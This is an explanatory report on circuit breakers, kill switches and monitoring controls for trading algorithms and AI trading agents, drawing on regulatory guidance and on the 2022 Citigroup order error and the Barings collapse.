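In a hypothetical market, ten trading firms can each buy $10 million of shares a minute, and investors want to sell $80 million a minute. If one firm pauses, the other nine can still buy $90 million a minute, so the price barely moves. That firm's supervisor could reasonably conclude that pausing is harmless.

Now suppose that three firms pause together because they use similar alarms. The other seven can buy only $70 million a minute, so $10 million of selling a minute finds no buyer and the price falls. The fall sets off the alarm at a fourth firm, which doubles the shortfall to $20 million. Once eight firms have paused, the shortfall is $60 million a minute. Each firm followed a rule that would have been safe if no other firm had followed it. The staff report also says, in the passage that Misunderstood Finance reposted, that one participant's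 withdrawal may do little but many at once can create a crisis.

Getting the firms back is also difficult. The first to return faces $80 million a minute of selling but can handle only $10 million, so each firm waits for the others. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this kind of downward spiral to a bank run, in which depositors who would otherwise leave their money alone withdraw it because they expect everyone else to.

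A pause across the whole exchange protects firms in ways that a supervisor with a kill switch for one firm's agents cannot. Unlike ten firms pausing separately, it also stops the sellers, so the price cannot fall further while firms check their systems. A firm gives its competitors no advantage by waiting, and all the firms know when trading will restart, so they can return together.

### Circuit breakers and the rush to beat them

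Exchanges have long used this idea in circuit breakers, automatic rules that pause trading when a threshold is crossed. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares. US markets adopted market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Since 2013, these have paused trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again at 13%, and stopped it for the rest of the day at 20%.

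These rules would not have helped the quant funds in August 2007. The S&P 500 was rising when their losses began, and its 2.95% fall on the Thursday was far too small to reach a threshold. The 2010 crash did not trigger the market-wide breaker then in force either, although the Dow was at one point about 9% below the previous day's close. Regulators responded by working on pauses for individual shares. These did not prevent disorderly trading on the morning of 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, appeared to diverge from the value of their holdings.

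The main objection to circuit breakers concerns what happens before they trigger. An investor who expects to be locked in has a reason to sell early. Suppose you own $10 million of shares and want to sell them today. Selling immediately in a falling market costs you an extra $30,000. If the market closes before you sell, you expect to lose another $200,000 by the time it reopens. Selling now makes sense if

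*p* × $200,000 > $30,000

where *p* is the chance of a closure. That is true whenever *p* is above 15%. But your sale pushes the market closer to the threshold, which raises *p* for everyone else and gives them a reason to sell too.

Economists have long made this argument. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker may lead investors to trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make price swings larger. The most developed version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing (2024), models a market in which investors know that a large enough fall will close it. Chen and colleagues found that prices become much more volatile and trading surges as the market nears the threshold. The volatility makes the market more likely to reach the threshold, which they call the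 magnet effect. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that a breaker also tends to lower share prices.

In January 2016, China began using a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day the rule was in force. It did so again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues studied price discovery, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days and judged the breakers a failure.

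The design encouraged investors to rush to sell. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock them in until the next day, so *p* and the cost of waiting were both high. But we can't tell from this episode how much of the fall the rule caused, because Chinese shares were already under heavy pressure and no one can observe the same two mornings without a circuit breaker. The model by Chen and colleagues strengthens the evidence. They also tested its predictions against market data and found support for them.

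Pauses can still be useful. In the example above, the incentive to sell early depends on how much you would lose if trading stopped. You would lose very little in a five-second pause, so hardly anyone would pay $30,000 to avoid one, but many people would pay that to avoid a closure lasting until the next day. This may be one reason the futures pause in 2010 worked better than the closures in China, although the two markets differed in many other ways.

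Chen and his co-authors find that the overall effect of circuit breakers on investors depends on why those investors are trading, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A breaker does harm when it stops people from passing risks to others better able to bear them, and it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation. An exchange cannot easily tell which kind of trading it is interrupting.

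### Should markets with AI agents have their own brake?

The Bank of England spent much of 2026 considering whether AI agents could cause a crisis of this kind. In March its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In April, Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs (Bruce, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Herding here means many agents making the same trade at the same time.

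In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibilities that markets may already be resilient enough, or that developers might be able to build public aims into their agents' objectives. An agent built that way might keep buying in a crisis when its owner's interests alone would favor stopping. Breeden presented the kill switch as a question for research and did not propose a rule, though some press coverage, such as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, led with it.

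Her concern resembles what happened in 2007. The quant funds shared data and risk models, and trading firms may soon share a handful of language models. If those models react alike to the same news, agents built on them could all sell at once. Financial Policy Committee member Jonathan Hall warned in November that agents could also threaten liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

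The committee's November assessment, as Business Quarter summarises it, adds that such harm could occur even if every agent works as its owner intended. This is a serious problem for supervision inside firms, because a supervisor looking for malfunctions would find none and would have no reason to use the kill switch until the losses arrived. By then, other supervisors would probably be starting to use theirs. The committee judged that the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and it wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority.

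A market-wide brake could take two forms. One would pause everybody, as existing circuit breakers do, and would create the same incentive to sell before trading stops. Agents might respond to that incentive faster than people do, and an agent that learns from rewards could discover it without being told.

The other, which sounds better targeted, would switch off only the AI agents. This could repeat the mistake of 2010. If six of the ten firms in the earlier example bought through AI agents, switching those agents off would cut the market's buying capacity from $100 million a minute to $40 million. Prices would fall faster unless the agents were also doing most of the selling. The authorities would also need to know which orders came from AI agents. Business Quarter notes that institutions still have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it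 had.

### What Project Logos has found about herding

Project Logos is meant to provide evidence on these questions. The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank. The project had published no findings on herding by the end of November, when Business Quarter described the work as continuing.

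According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the team is building a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others run on language models. It will compare how the two groups divide their money among investments under the same conditions, and look for circumstances that make their decisions more or less alike. The project's poster also includes plans to test stress and interventions that might change the agents' behaviour. The comparison with rule-following managers matters because the 2007 funds herded without any language models. To justify a special brake for AI agents, the project would have to show that they herd more than ordinary programs do, or in ways that existing circuit breakers miss.

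Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated a stock market with language-model agents and found that they kept consistently to the strategies he gave them. If this holds in real markets, how much agents' trades differ would depend largely on how much their instructions differ, and firms that copied a popular strategy would crowd into the same trades. In the public trading contests mentioned earlier, though, models made very different decisions from identical instructions. But those contests were between different models, and the risk of crowding is greatest when many firms use the same one.

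Agents can also herd by all stopping. In a 2025 simulation, Vidler found that even a slight reluctance to trade, written into the language model behind the agents, stopped trading completely. This is an extreme version of what happened in May 2010. A kill switch would not help, because the agents have already stopped.

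## How a kill switch is built: the European rule and the Citigroup error of 2022

Since January 2018, European law has required investment firms to have a kill switch for their own trading agents, though a brake for whole markets is still only an idea. The requirement is part of RTS 6, a technical standard for algorithmic trading. The UK kept the standard when it left the EU, and UK and EU regulators have since added guidance on how a switch should work. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London tested much of this design by accidentally ordering the sale of $444 billion of shares.

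### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the standard, headed *Kill functionality*, has three short clauses. The first requires a firm to be able to cancel "any or all" of its open orders immediately in an emergency, on whichever trading venues it has sent them to. The word "any" matters because a firm that could only cancel everything would have to pull the orders of all its sound agents, including those protecting a hedge, to stop one bad agent.

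The second clause extends the power to orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. A broker must therefore be able to cancel the orders of a customer's agent as well as its own.

The third requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent. Without that information, it would not know which orders to pull. Knight's staff had this problem in 2012, when unwanted shares piled up in an account that did not show where they came from.

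Article 12 does not require a firm to close its positions, so the firm keeps whatever the agent has already bought. It doesn't mention blocking new orders either, so an agent that is still running could send more a moment later.

Other parts of the standard fill some of these gaps. Article 14 requires a firm to have a policy on when to use the kill function, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, and a plan for managing the orders and positions left behind. The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and must test its arrangements every year. The testing rules, reproduced in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also require a firm to be able to switch off an algorithm in stressed markets where necessary.

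Leaving flattening out of the emergency measure makes sense, because a rule that forced every halted agent to sell at once would have made August 2007 worse. But the supervisor then has to decide what to do with the positions while the market is moving, and a firm without a plan may have to sell at a discount, as Knight did with its unwanted shares.

Article 12 also does not specify whether a firm needs one button that cancels everything. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems can use a combination of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision is enough to immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. So the share desk and the futures desk may have separate switches, but one person's decision must be enough to set off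 both. If each desk had to agree separately, an agent could go on trading one half of a hedge after someone had stopped the other.

### What ESMA added in 2026

In February 2026, ESMA went further in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect (*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*).

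ESMA's examples of material changes include changing "kill switch logic" and retraining a machine-learning component. A firm has to approve, record and time-stamp any material change, and should consider retesting. Suppose an engineer edits a switch so that it leaves futures orders alone, to avoid breaking hedges. If the edit is wrong, the switch may miss all the orders in a market, and nobody will know until someone presses it. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, which is a particular risk with agents that keep learning.

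Firms that rent an agent from a supplier should have the unconditional power to monitor, suspend or terminate the agent's trading without the supplier's consent or help. A firm that can halt an agent only by phoning the supplier's support line would not meet this standard.

ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic if software chose the price, timing or quantity, even when a person approves each order. Software that only points out an opportunity is outside the definition, unless an algorithm carries out the trade. The rules therefore cover a language model that drafts complete orders for a trader to approve, although it would not count as an agent in the sense used here.

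Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the law behind it, mentions AI, so ESMA applies the existing duties to it. ESMA expects national regulators to check how firms take AI into account in their yearly self-assessment, and it wants firms to account for unpredictable trading signals, including those from generative AI, when they set order limits. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, so ESMA concludes that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

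That last demand is in tension with FMSB's advice to put less effort into explaining a model's inner workings and more into monitoring its outputs. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. A general understanding is probably enough to decide whether to halt an agent. A supervisor who knows what the agent is supposed to do and what its orders normally look like can recognise many faults without knowing how the model reached a particular trade.

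### Why the AI Act's stop button does not reach trading agents

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems. Under its Article 14 (unrelated to Article 14 of RTS 6), people must be able to oversee such a system while it is in use, override its outputs, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

ESMA confirms that the AI Act's high-risk list currently excludes AI-based algorithmic trading. According to CMS, the financial uses on the list include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A bank may therefore need a stop button under the Act for software that assesses loan applications but not for an agent that trades shares. An agent that deals directly with people may still have to meet the Act's lighter transparency duties.

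Under the Act as passed, Article 14 would apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. Neither date affects trading agents unless the EU adds them to the list, which it reviews every year. CMS thinks adding them would go against the recent trend among regulators and could make EU markets less competitive.

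For an investment firm, the exclusion makes little practical difference, since RTS 6 already requires the firm to be able to cancel its agents' orders. The AI Act would mainly add the idea of a safe state. If an agent has just lost half of a hedge, cancelling its orders and blocking new ones stops the agent but leaves the firm exposed.

### The layers around the switch

A kill switch works alongside controls meant to make it unnecessary. FIA suggests that a switch may be redundant if the trader, the broker and the exchange all adequately check orders before execution. The table combines FIA's guidance with ESMA's.

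| Layer | What it can stop automatically | Who can halt the agent there |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Orders based on stale or implausible prices; the same trade repeated too many times | The trader in charge |
| The firm's risk system | Orders that breach limits on size, price or position | Risk staff independent of the trader |
| The broker | Orders that breach the limits set for that customer | The broker, whose halt the customer cannot undo |
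| The exchange | Orders too large for the market; floods of messages | Exchange staff, or people the firm or broker has registered |

The limit on repeated trades counts how often a strategy trades and re-enters the market without a person stepping in, and disables the strategy when the count reaches a set number. Each of the 212 orders that set off Knight's faulty code led to about seven trades a second on average. A limit of 100 would have stopped the trading from each order after about 14 seconds. The right number depends on the strategy, so FIA leaves it to the firm.

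Exchanges and firms also cap the number of messages an agent can send per second. FIA insists that such a cap must never reject a cancellation. Otherwise a runaway agent could use up the allowance with new orders and leave its supervisor unable to cancel them.

If the firm's own network fails, the firm can lose both its trading connection and its backup channel for cancelling orders. FIA notes that the exchange's cancel-on-disconnect service is then the only mechanical way to remove the orders. The supervisor has to decide in advance, for each agent, whether to use it.

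The most specific guidance on the switch itself comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. In its statement on algorithmic trading, the PRA expects firms to have both manual and automatic controls that stop trading or cut off a user's access (PRA, 2018). These controls cover the new orders that Article 12 leaves out. A firm needs both kinds because an automatic trigger is faster, while a person can respond to a fault that nobody wrote a rule for.

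Unlike stopping, restarting always requires a person. This is sensible because an agent that could restart itself might repeat the fault. The written procedure should name who may restart trading, list the points to consider before stopping or restarting, and cover what happens to open orders. Someone must be responsible for the switch, and the firm must test it periodically, including how fast it works.

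FIA suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to press the kill switch. The trader knows the agent best but may have the most to lose from halting it. ESMA requires a second group to monitor trading independently of the first, and excludes the head of the trading desk from it. ESMA also excludes the IT department, which it doesn't consider equipped to challenge a trader. Knight had relied on its technologists when its trading system malfunctioned.

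Staff should have options short of a full halt. Under ESMA's guidance, they can respond to an alert by stopping one order, or by stopping an algorithm for a single share, market or client. They can also stop the whole algorithm, withdraw from a market or use the kill function.

There is little public evidence on how well firms' kill switches work. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found adequate pre-trade checks at all of them, but some firms were unclear about who was responsible for the checks, and some lists of algorithms did not show who was approved to operate each one. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to an information request, disclosed that the regulator had used attestations, formal confirmations that a firm will put things right, with two firms. The published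 findings did not cover the speed or reliability of kill switches.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

Citigroup's error shows how these layers perform together. Two regulators investigated it, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe it in unusual detail.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order-entry screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of orders in 349 shares worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

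The trader did check the size, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a default price of minus one and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and chose to override. A second box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to give final confirmation.

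The orders went to an execution algorithm, a rule-following agent that was to spread the sales over the rest of the day. The algorithm worked as designed, but the instruction it received was absurd.

| What happened to the $444 billion | Value |
|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
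| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94% of the basket, but what got through still did damage. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

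### The hard block that London did not have

The hard blocks applied to each order separately, rejecting any worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. London had no hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled all 349 orders before any reached the market.

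London did have a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, and the order triggered it. But the missing price feed affected this check too, and the trader saw only a warning that the system could not value the basket for lack of market data. A check should reject an order when it cannot measure what it is supposed to limit. For a simpler case, FIA similarly advises that systems should refuse orders in any instrument that has no size limit.

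Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the error. The control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

The outer layers were unlikely to help because the algorithm split each order into small pieces before sending them out. An exchange checking the size of incoming orders would have seen only sales of ordinary size. ESMA now expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as to the pieces, and to check that the pieces don't add up to more than the original. The second check would not have caught this error, because the original order was itself the mistake.

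Within two weeks Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London, cut the limit on a single share's order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. These limits are still loose. A trader who meant to sell $500,000 of shares and made the same mistake would create a basket worth about $3.8 billion, too small to trigger the new block. The other limits might stop part of it. A limit based on the desk's usual order size would be tighter, but it would also reject more genuine orders.

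### Fourteen minutes to cancel

The erroneous orders were live for 13 minutes and 50 seconds. The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 on a screen showing the desk's overall exposure. According to the PRA, the trader was looking at it to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The screen showed a fast-growing position of $800 million that gained when shares fell, when it should have shown one of about $1.1 billion that gained when they rose.

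The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 "after several attempts". The regulators do not explain why the first attempts failed. The trader knew something was wrong for the last three and a half minutes, a quarter of the time the orders were live. If the algorithm sold at an even pace, it sold about $350 million of the $1.4 billion in those minutes.

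Neither regulator listed a breach of Article 12, and the trader was using the ordinary order system rather than an emergency switch. But the incident shows why the PRA wants firms to time their switches, since a control that takes several attempts is not immediate, even if it is described that way in writing.

Citigroup had also been slow to stop a fault a year earlier. At 2:27 p.m. one day in May 2021, an exchange noticed that the bank was sending it about 600 orders a second in one stock. An IT team asked a trading desk for approval and then cancelled the order by hand, finishing at 2:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At a steady 600 a second, that many orders would take about half an hour, so the fault probably began about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed it.

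The cause was a software bug. When technicians switched off some redundant checks in January 2021, the bug also disabled a check for duplicate orders. The PRA adds that the monitoring staff saw no alerts because the disabled check should have produced them. A lack of alerts can mean either that nothing is wrong or that a check isn't working, and only a test can show which. Citigroup tested its algorithms and controls one system at a time and did not follow an order through all the systems.

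### Why the monitoring staff did not act

In principle, three teams could have caught the 2022 error before the trader did. The first, which watched orders from Citigroup's own desks, was short-staffed, with a position vacant for a year. It was on planned leave that morning, and at 8:48, eight minutes before the order, it handed its duties to a desk that normally watched orders from clients.

Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46 the covering desk's monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and showed that they all came from one trader on one desk. Nobody escalated them. The staff were busy answering clients who wanted to know why the market was falling, and they phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. They did not initially think that it might be Citigroup's own order, and a senior manager told them so after the trader had cancelled it.

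This is understandable, because the desk did not ordinarily deal with alerts about internal orders, and its staff may have had little sense of what a normal morning looked like. Markets also usually fall for reasons outside the firm. But checking would have taken little effort. If someone had phoned the trader and the order had been cancelled by 8:58, the algorithm, selling at the same even pace, would have sold roughly $135 million of shares, less than a tenth of the final amount.

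A third team monitored for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only eight. It emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The covering desk could also release suspended orders back into the market. It did not do so, but if its staff had mistaken the suspensions for false alarms, they could have restarted $163 billion of sales. Firms may need to restrict who can restart orders more tightly than who can stop them.

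### Warnings that people learn to ignore

The trader would have had to go through about 40 screens of text to read all 711 warnings. The law firm Linklaters suggests that the pop-up's design may have trained traders to click through it. People stop reading warnings after seeing many that turn out to be harmless, which is often called warning fatigue.

Some evidence for this comes from Citigroup. In November 2020 a trader on the same kind of desk closed a pop-up that had flagged a real fault, which led to a minor loss. The trader indicated that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. The regulators did not establish why the trader in 2022 clicked through, so habit is a likely but unproven explanation.

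ESMA recommends soft blocks that need active input to dismiss, such as retyping the order's details. A trader who believed that 58 million was the right entry would probably have retyped it in the same box, but having to type the total value in dollars would have forced a comparison between $58 million and $196 billion. The final confirmation box displayed the right figure and the trader still accepted it, so displaying it wasn't enough. Hard blocks are more reliable for errors this large, and fewer soft blocks would make the remaining ones easier to take seriously.

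AI agents could make the problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an automated system get less practice at the task and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are less prepared when they need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. AI agents also produce plans, tool calls and permission requests faster than anyone can review them, and many supervisors respond by approving whatever the agent asks.

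The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on people's reactions, so careless approvals could reinforce the approved behaviour in the next version.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on other people's studies, none of which measured traders supervising trading agents. Much of its evidence on AI agents concerns programmers. Professional traders watch profit and loss all day, which may keep them more alert than someone reviewing code. The trader in the 2022 Citigroup error seems to have had a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill, since the trader found the error only a few minutes after noticing that the exposure figure looked wrong.

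Even so, their remedies suit a trading floor. They recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, training to recognise fatigue, and regular practice at the underlying task. The periodic kill-switch tests that UK supervisors already expect could double as practice if the people who would make the decision took part instead of leaving the test to engineers. The pauses belong before an order goes out or an agent restarts. Adding them to the switch would lengthen the detection delay, and the screen should already show whatever a supervisor needs to know about hedges.

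They also propose rotating supervisors to protect their attention. The Citigroup error is a reason to do this carefully, because the people on duty had taken over only eight minutes before the order and were watching alerts they did not normally handle. Rotation can keep supervisors fresh, but each needs enough time with an agent to know how it normally trades.

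## Profits nobody could explain: Barings and Two Sigma

A supervisor who knows how an agent normally trades can also notice when it earns more than it should, but people are slow to question gains. Managers at Barings, a London merchant bank, admired profits that did not exist for two years before the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995. The trader, Nick Leeson, was human, but his managers had the same problem as someone supervising software. They had not approved each trade and had to judge whether the results made sense.

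### What Barings thought it was earning

Leeson, who was 28 when the bank failed, ran its futures business in Singapore. Barings allowed him only to carry out clients' orders and to do a kind of arbitrage it called switching. Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson was supposed to buy on the cheaper exchange, sell the same amount on the more expensive one, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. If the Nikkei fell in the meantime, his loss on one exchange would match his gain on the other. He also did this with Japanese government bond futures.

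The Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), compared the profits Leeson reported with his actual results. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, reproduces the figures. The last column shows the average reported profit per month.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual result | Reported profit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £0.7 million |
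| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £2.4 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £9.3 million |

The reported monthly profit more than tripled in 1994 and then nearly quadrupled. At one point managers acknowledged that switching produced over 60% of the revenue of Barings' derivatives business worldwide, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). This should have seemed strange, because any firm with access to both exchanges can trade on price differences between them, and competition tends to shrink those differences. Rivals with more capital and larger trading teams were not making similar profits.

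Leeson was in fact betting on Japanese shares and bonds without permission, in an account numbered 88888 that he kept out of the reports to London. To make switching look profitable, he traded between this account and the official one, then had the settlements staff change the recorded prices. On 26 January 1995, the hidden account bought 16,276 Nikkei contracts from the official account at 18,210 on the exchange. Barings' books recorded an average price of 18,378. Each index point was worth 500 yen per contract, so the change moved

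16,276 × (18,378 − 18,210) × 500 yen ≈ 1.37 billion yen

or roughly $14 million. The official account showed that amount as profit and the hidden account showed it as a loss. The bank had bought from itself and gained nothing.

### Who noticed

Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry that he found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". His deputy, Andrew Tuckey, recalled a general discussion of whether somebody else could do the same. That was the right question, but he seems to have asked it mainly to protect the business. Senior managers also did not know which product was supposed to be making the money. They assumed that most of the switching profit came from the Nikkei, but in 1994 the Nikkei trades accounted for only $7.4 million of it, against $37.5 million from government bonds.

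Ron Baker and Mary Walz, the senior derivatives managers above Leeson, thought that good communication between offices and a large flow of client orders gave Singapore an advantage. The inquiry thought they misunderstood the business, since the exchanges were open and competitive. Baker and Walz had doubts about Singapore's accounting records, and in late 1994 they asked for better answers. The Independent reported that a review around the turn of the year satisfied them about funding costs. The group treasurer, Tony Hawes, pointed out that nobody had yet reconciled the loans to clients. The follow-up went to the regional operations manager, Simon Jones, and to Leeson himself.

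The staff who sent Leeson cash had the best evidence that something was wrong. A futures exchange demands cash each day from traders whose positions have lost money. In a properly matched trade, losses on one exchange come with gains on the other, so the combined need for cash should be modest. Leeson asked for $835 million in the first two months of 1995, when the whole bank had reported capital of about $615 million. His requests were usually round sums, split equally between clients' positions and the bank's own, which was extremely unlikely if the positions were real. Hawes distrusted the figures but blamed sloppy bookkeeping, and a settlements manager remembered joking about how the department was run.

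Barings' internal auditors had identified the underlying weakness in August 1994. Leeson ran both the trading desk and the back office, whose staff record trades and check them against outside statements. The auditors called this "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four duties, but he gave up none. According to The Independent, the same audit advised keeping Leeson as long as possible for the sake of profits.

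On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to complain of a $116 million shortfall in account 88888, where Leeson was hiding his losses, and Jones let Leeson draft the reply.

### Why nobody stopped him

The inquiry thought that managers should have seen the profits as "abnormal and questionable", as the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, put it (Hansard, 1995). One reason they did not was that Barings paid out about half its profits in bonuses. Davis (1995), in *Barings brought down by old-style approach*, calculated that Leeson's losses would have cut the bank's 1994 profit before bonuses and tax from £204.8 million to £19.8 million, and the bonus pool from £102.4 million to £9.9 million. Anyone who challenged Leeson's figures was therefore threatening nearly everyone's bonus. This does not prove that managers suppressed their doubts, since many may simply have believed him.

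Responsibility was also unclear. Leeson reported to local managers for some purposes and to product heads elsewhere for others, and each thought someone else was in charge of him. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* quotes the inquiry's finding that no manager accepted responsibility for his activities between October 1993 and the start of 1995. Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed* reports that the Singapore futures company's net profit rose from S$2 million in 1992 to S$20 million in 1993, which kept outsiders from interfering.

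Investigators in Singapore took a harsher view. According to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, their report accused the chief executive, Peter Norris, and the head of the Singapore office, James Bax, of concealing a £50 million discrepancy that outside auditors had found in January 1995. Both men denied it. The investigators also wrote that the claim to have believed in very good returns at little or no risk "totally lacks credibility". The two inquiries disagree about how much senior managers deliberately ignored, but on either account the reported profits were reason enough to investigate. An English court later disqualified Tuckey, Baker and a third director from managing companies for four to six years. According to *Directors' Duties*, a teaching note on the case, the judge found that nobody had ever objectively assessed Leeson's activities despite the unusually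 high profits.

London had something close to a kill switch because it supplied most of the cash Leeson needed to keep his positions. If managers had refused to send more until his requests matched known positions, the truth would probably have come out quickly. At the end of 1994 the hidden loss was £208 million and the group had capital of about £350 million, so Barings might well have survived if the loss had been discovered then. By 27 February 1995 the loss was £827 million, and closing the positions took it to £927 million. Davis reported in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled* that Leeson lost £278 million in five days, more than he had lost in the whole period before 1995.

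Cutting off the cash can also be a mistake. In 1993 the US subsidiary of Metallgesellschaft, a German industrial company, paid out $900 million in margin on oil futures. The parent refused to send more and closed the contracts at a loss. *Not Just One Man* argues that these were genuine hedges of the company's long-term obligations. On this account, Metallgesellschaft mistook hedges for losing bets, the opposite of the mistake Barings made when it funded bets it believed were hedges. Managers at neither firm could tell from the size of the cash demands what the positions were for.

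### Profit attribution

Profit attribution is a routine check, usually daily, that splits a trading result into the parts a firm can explain and a remainder. In a simple form,

*P* = (*e*₁ × *m*₁ + *e*₂ × *m*₂ + …) + *T* − *C* + *U*

where *P* is the reported profit, each *e* is the amount held in one market at the start of the day, and each *m* is that market's percentage move. *T* is the gain or loss on trades made during the day, *C* is costs such as fees and interest, and *U* is the unexplained profit.

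The agent described earlier booked $400,000 on $10 million of shares that rose 1%. If it recorded no trades and paid no costs that day, *U* is $300,000.

Now suppose the shares fall 3% instead and the agent reports a profit of zero. The shares should have lost $300,000, so the unexplained profit is again $300,000. A supervisor who watches only the total would miss it, because a profit of zero would set off neither a loss alarm nor a profit alarm.

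*U* is rarely exactly zero, because the firm may take its prices at slightly different times and the value of some contracts, such as options, does not change in proportion to the market. The firm should compare the remainder with its usual size. If it normally stays within $20,000 of zero, $300,000 is fifteen times the usual limit and needs an explanation.

| What the $300,000 may be | How it could arise | How to test it |
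|---|---|---|
| A wrong price | The books show the shares up 4% when they rose 1% | Value the position again using prices from an independent source |
| Hidden exposure | The agent really holds $40 million of shares | Compare the firm's records with the broker's statement and with the cash the broker demands |
| Undeclared trades | The agent made money on trades that are missing from the record | Match the firm's trades with the exchange's list, including which account was on the other side |
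| A new and legitimate edge | The agent found a better way to trade | Reconstruct the profit trade by trade, then see whether it recurs at a small size |

Simple hidden exposure like this also shows up over several days. If the agent holds an extra $30 million of shares, the remainder will be about +$300,000 when the market rises 1% and −$300,000 when it falls 1%. If the remainder keeps following the market, it probably comes from a position missing from the records.

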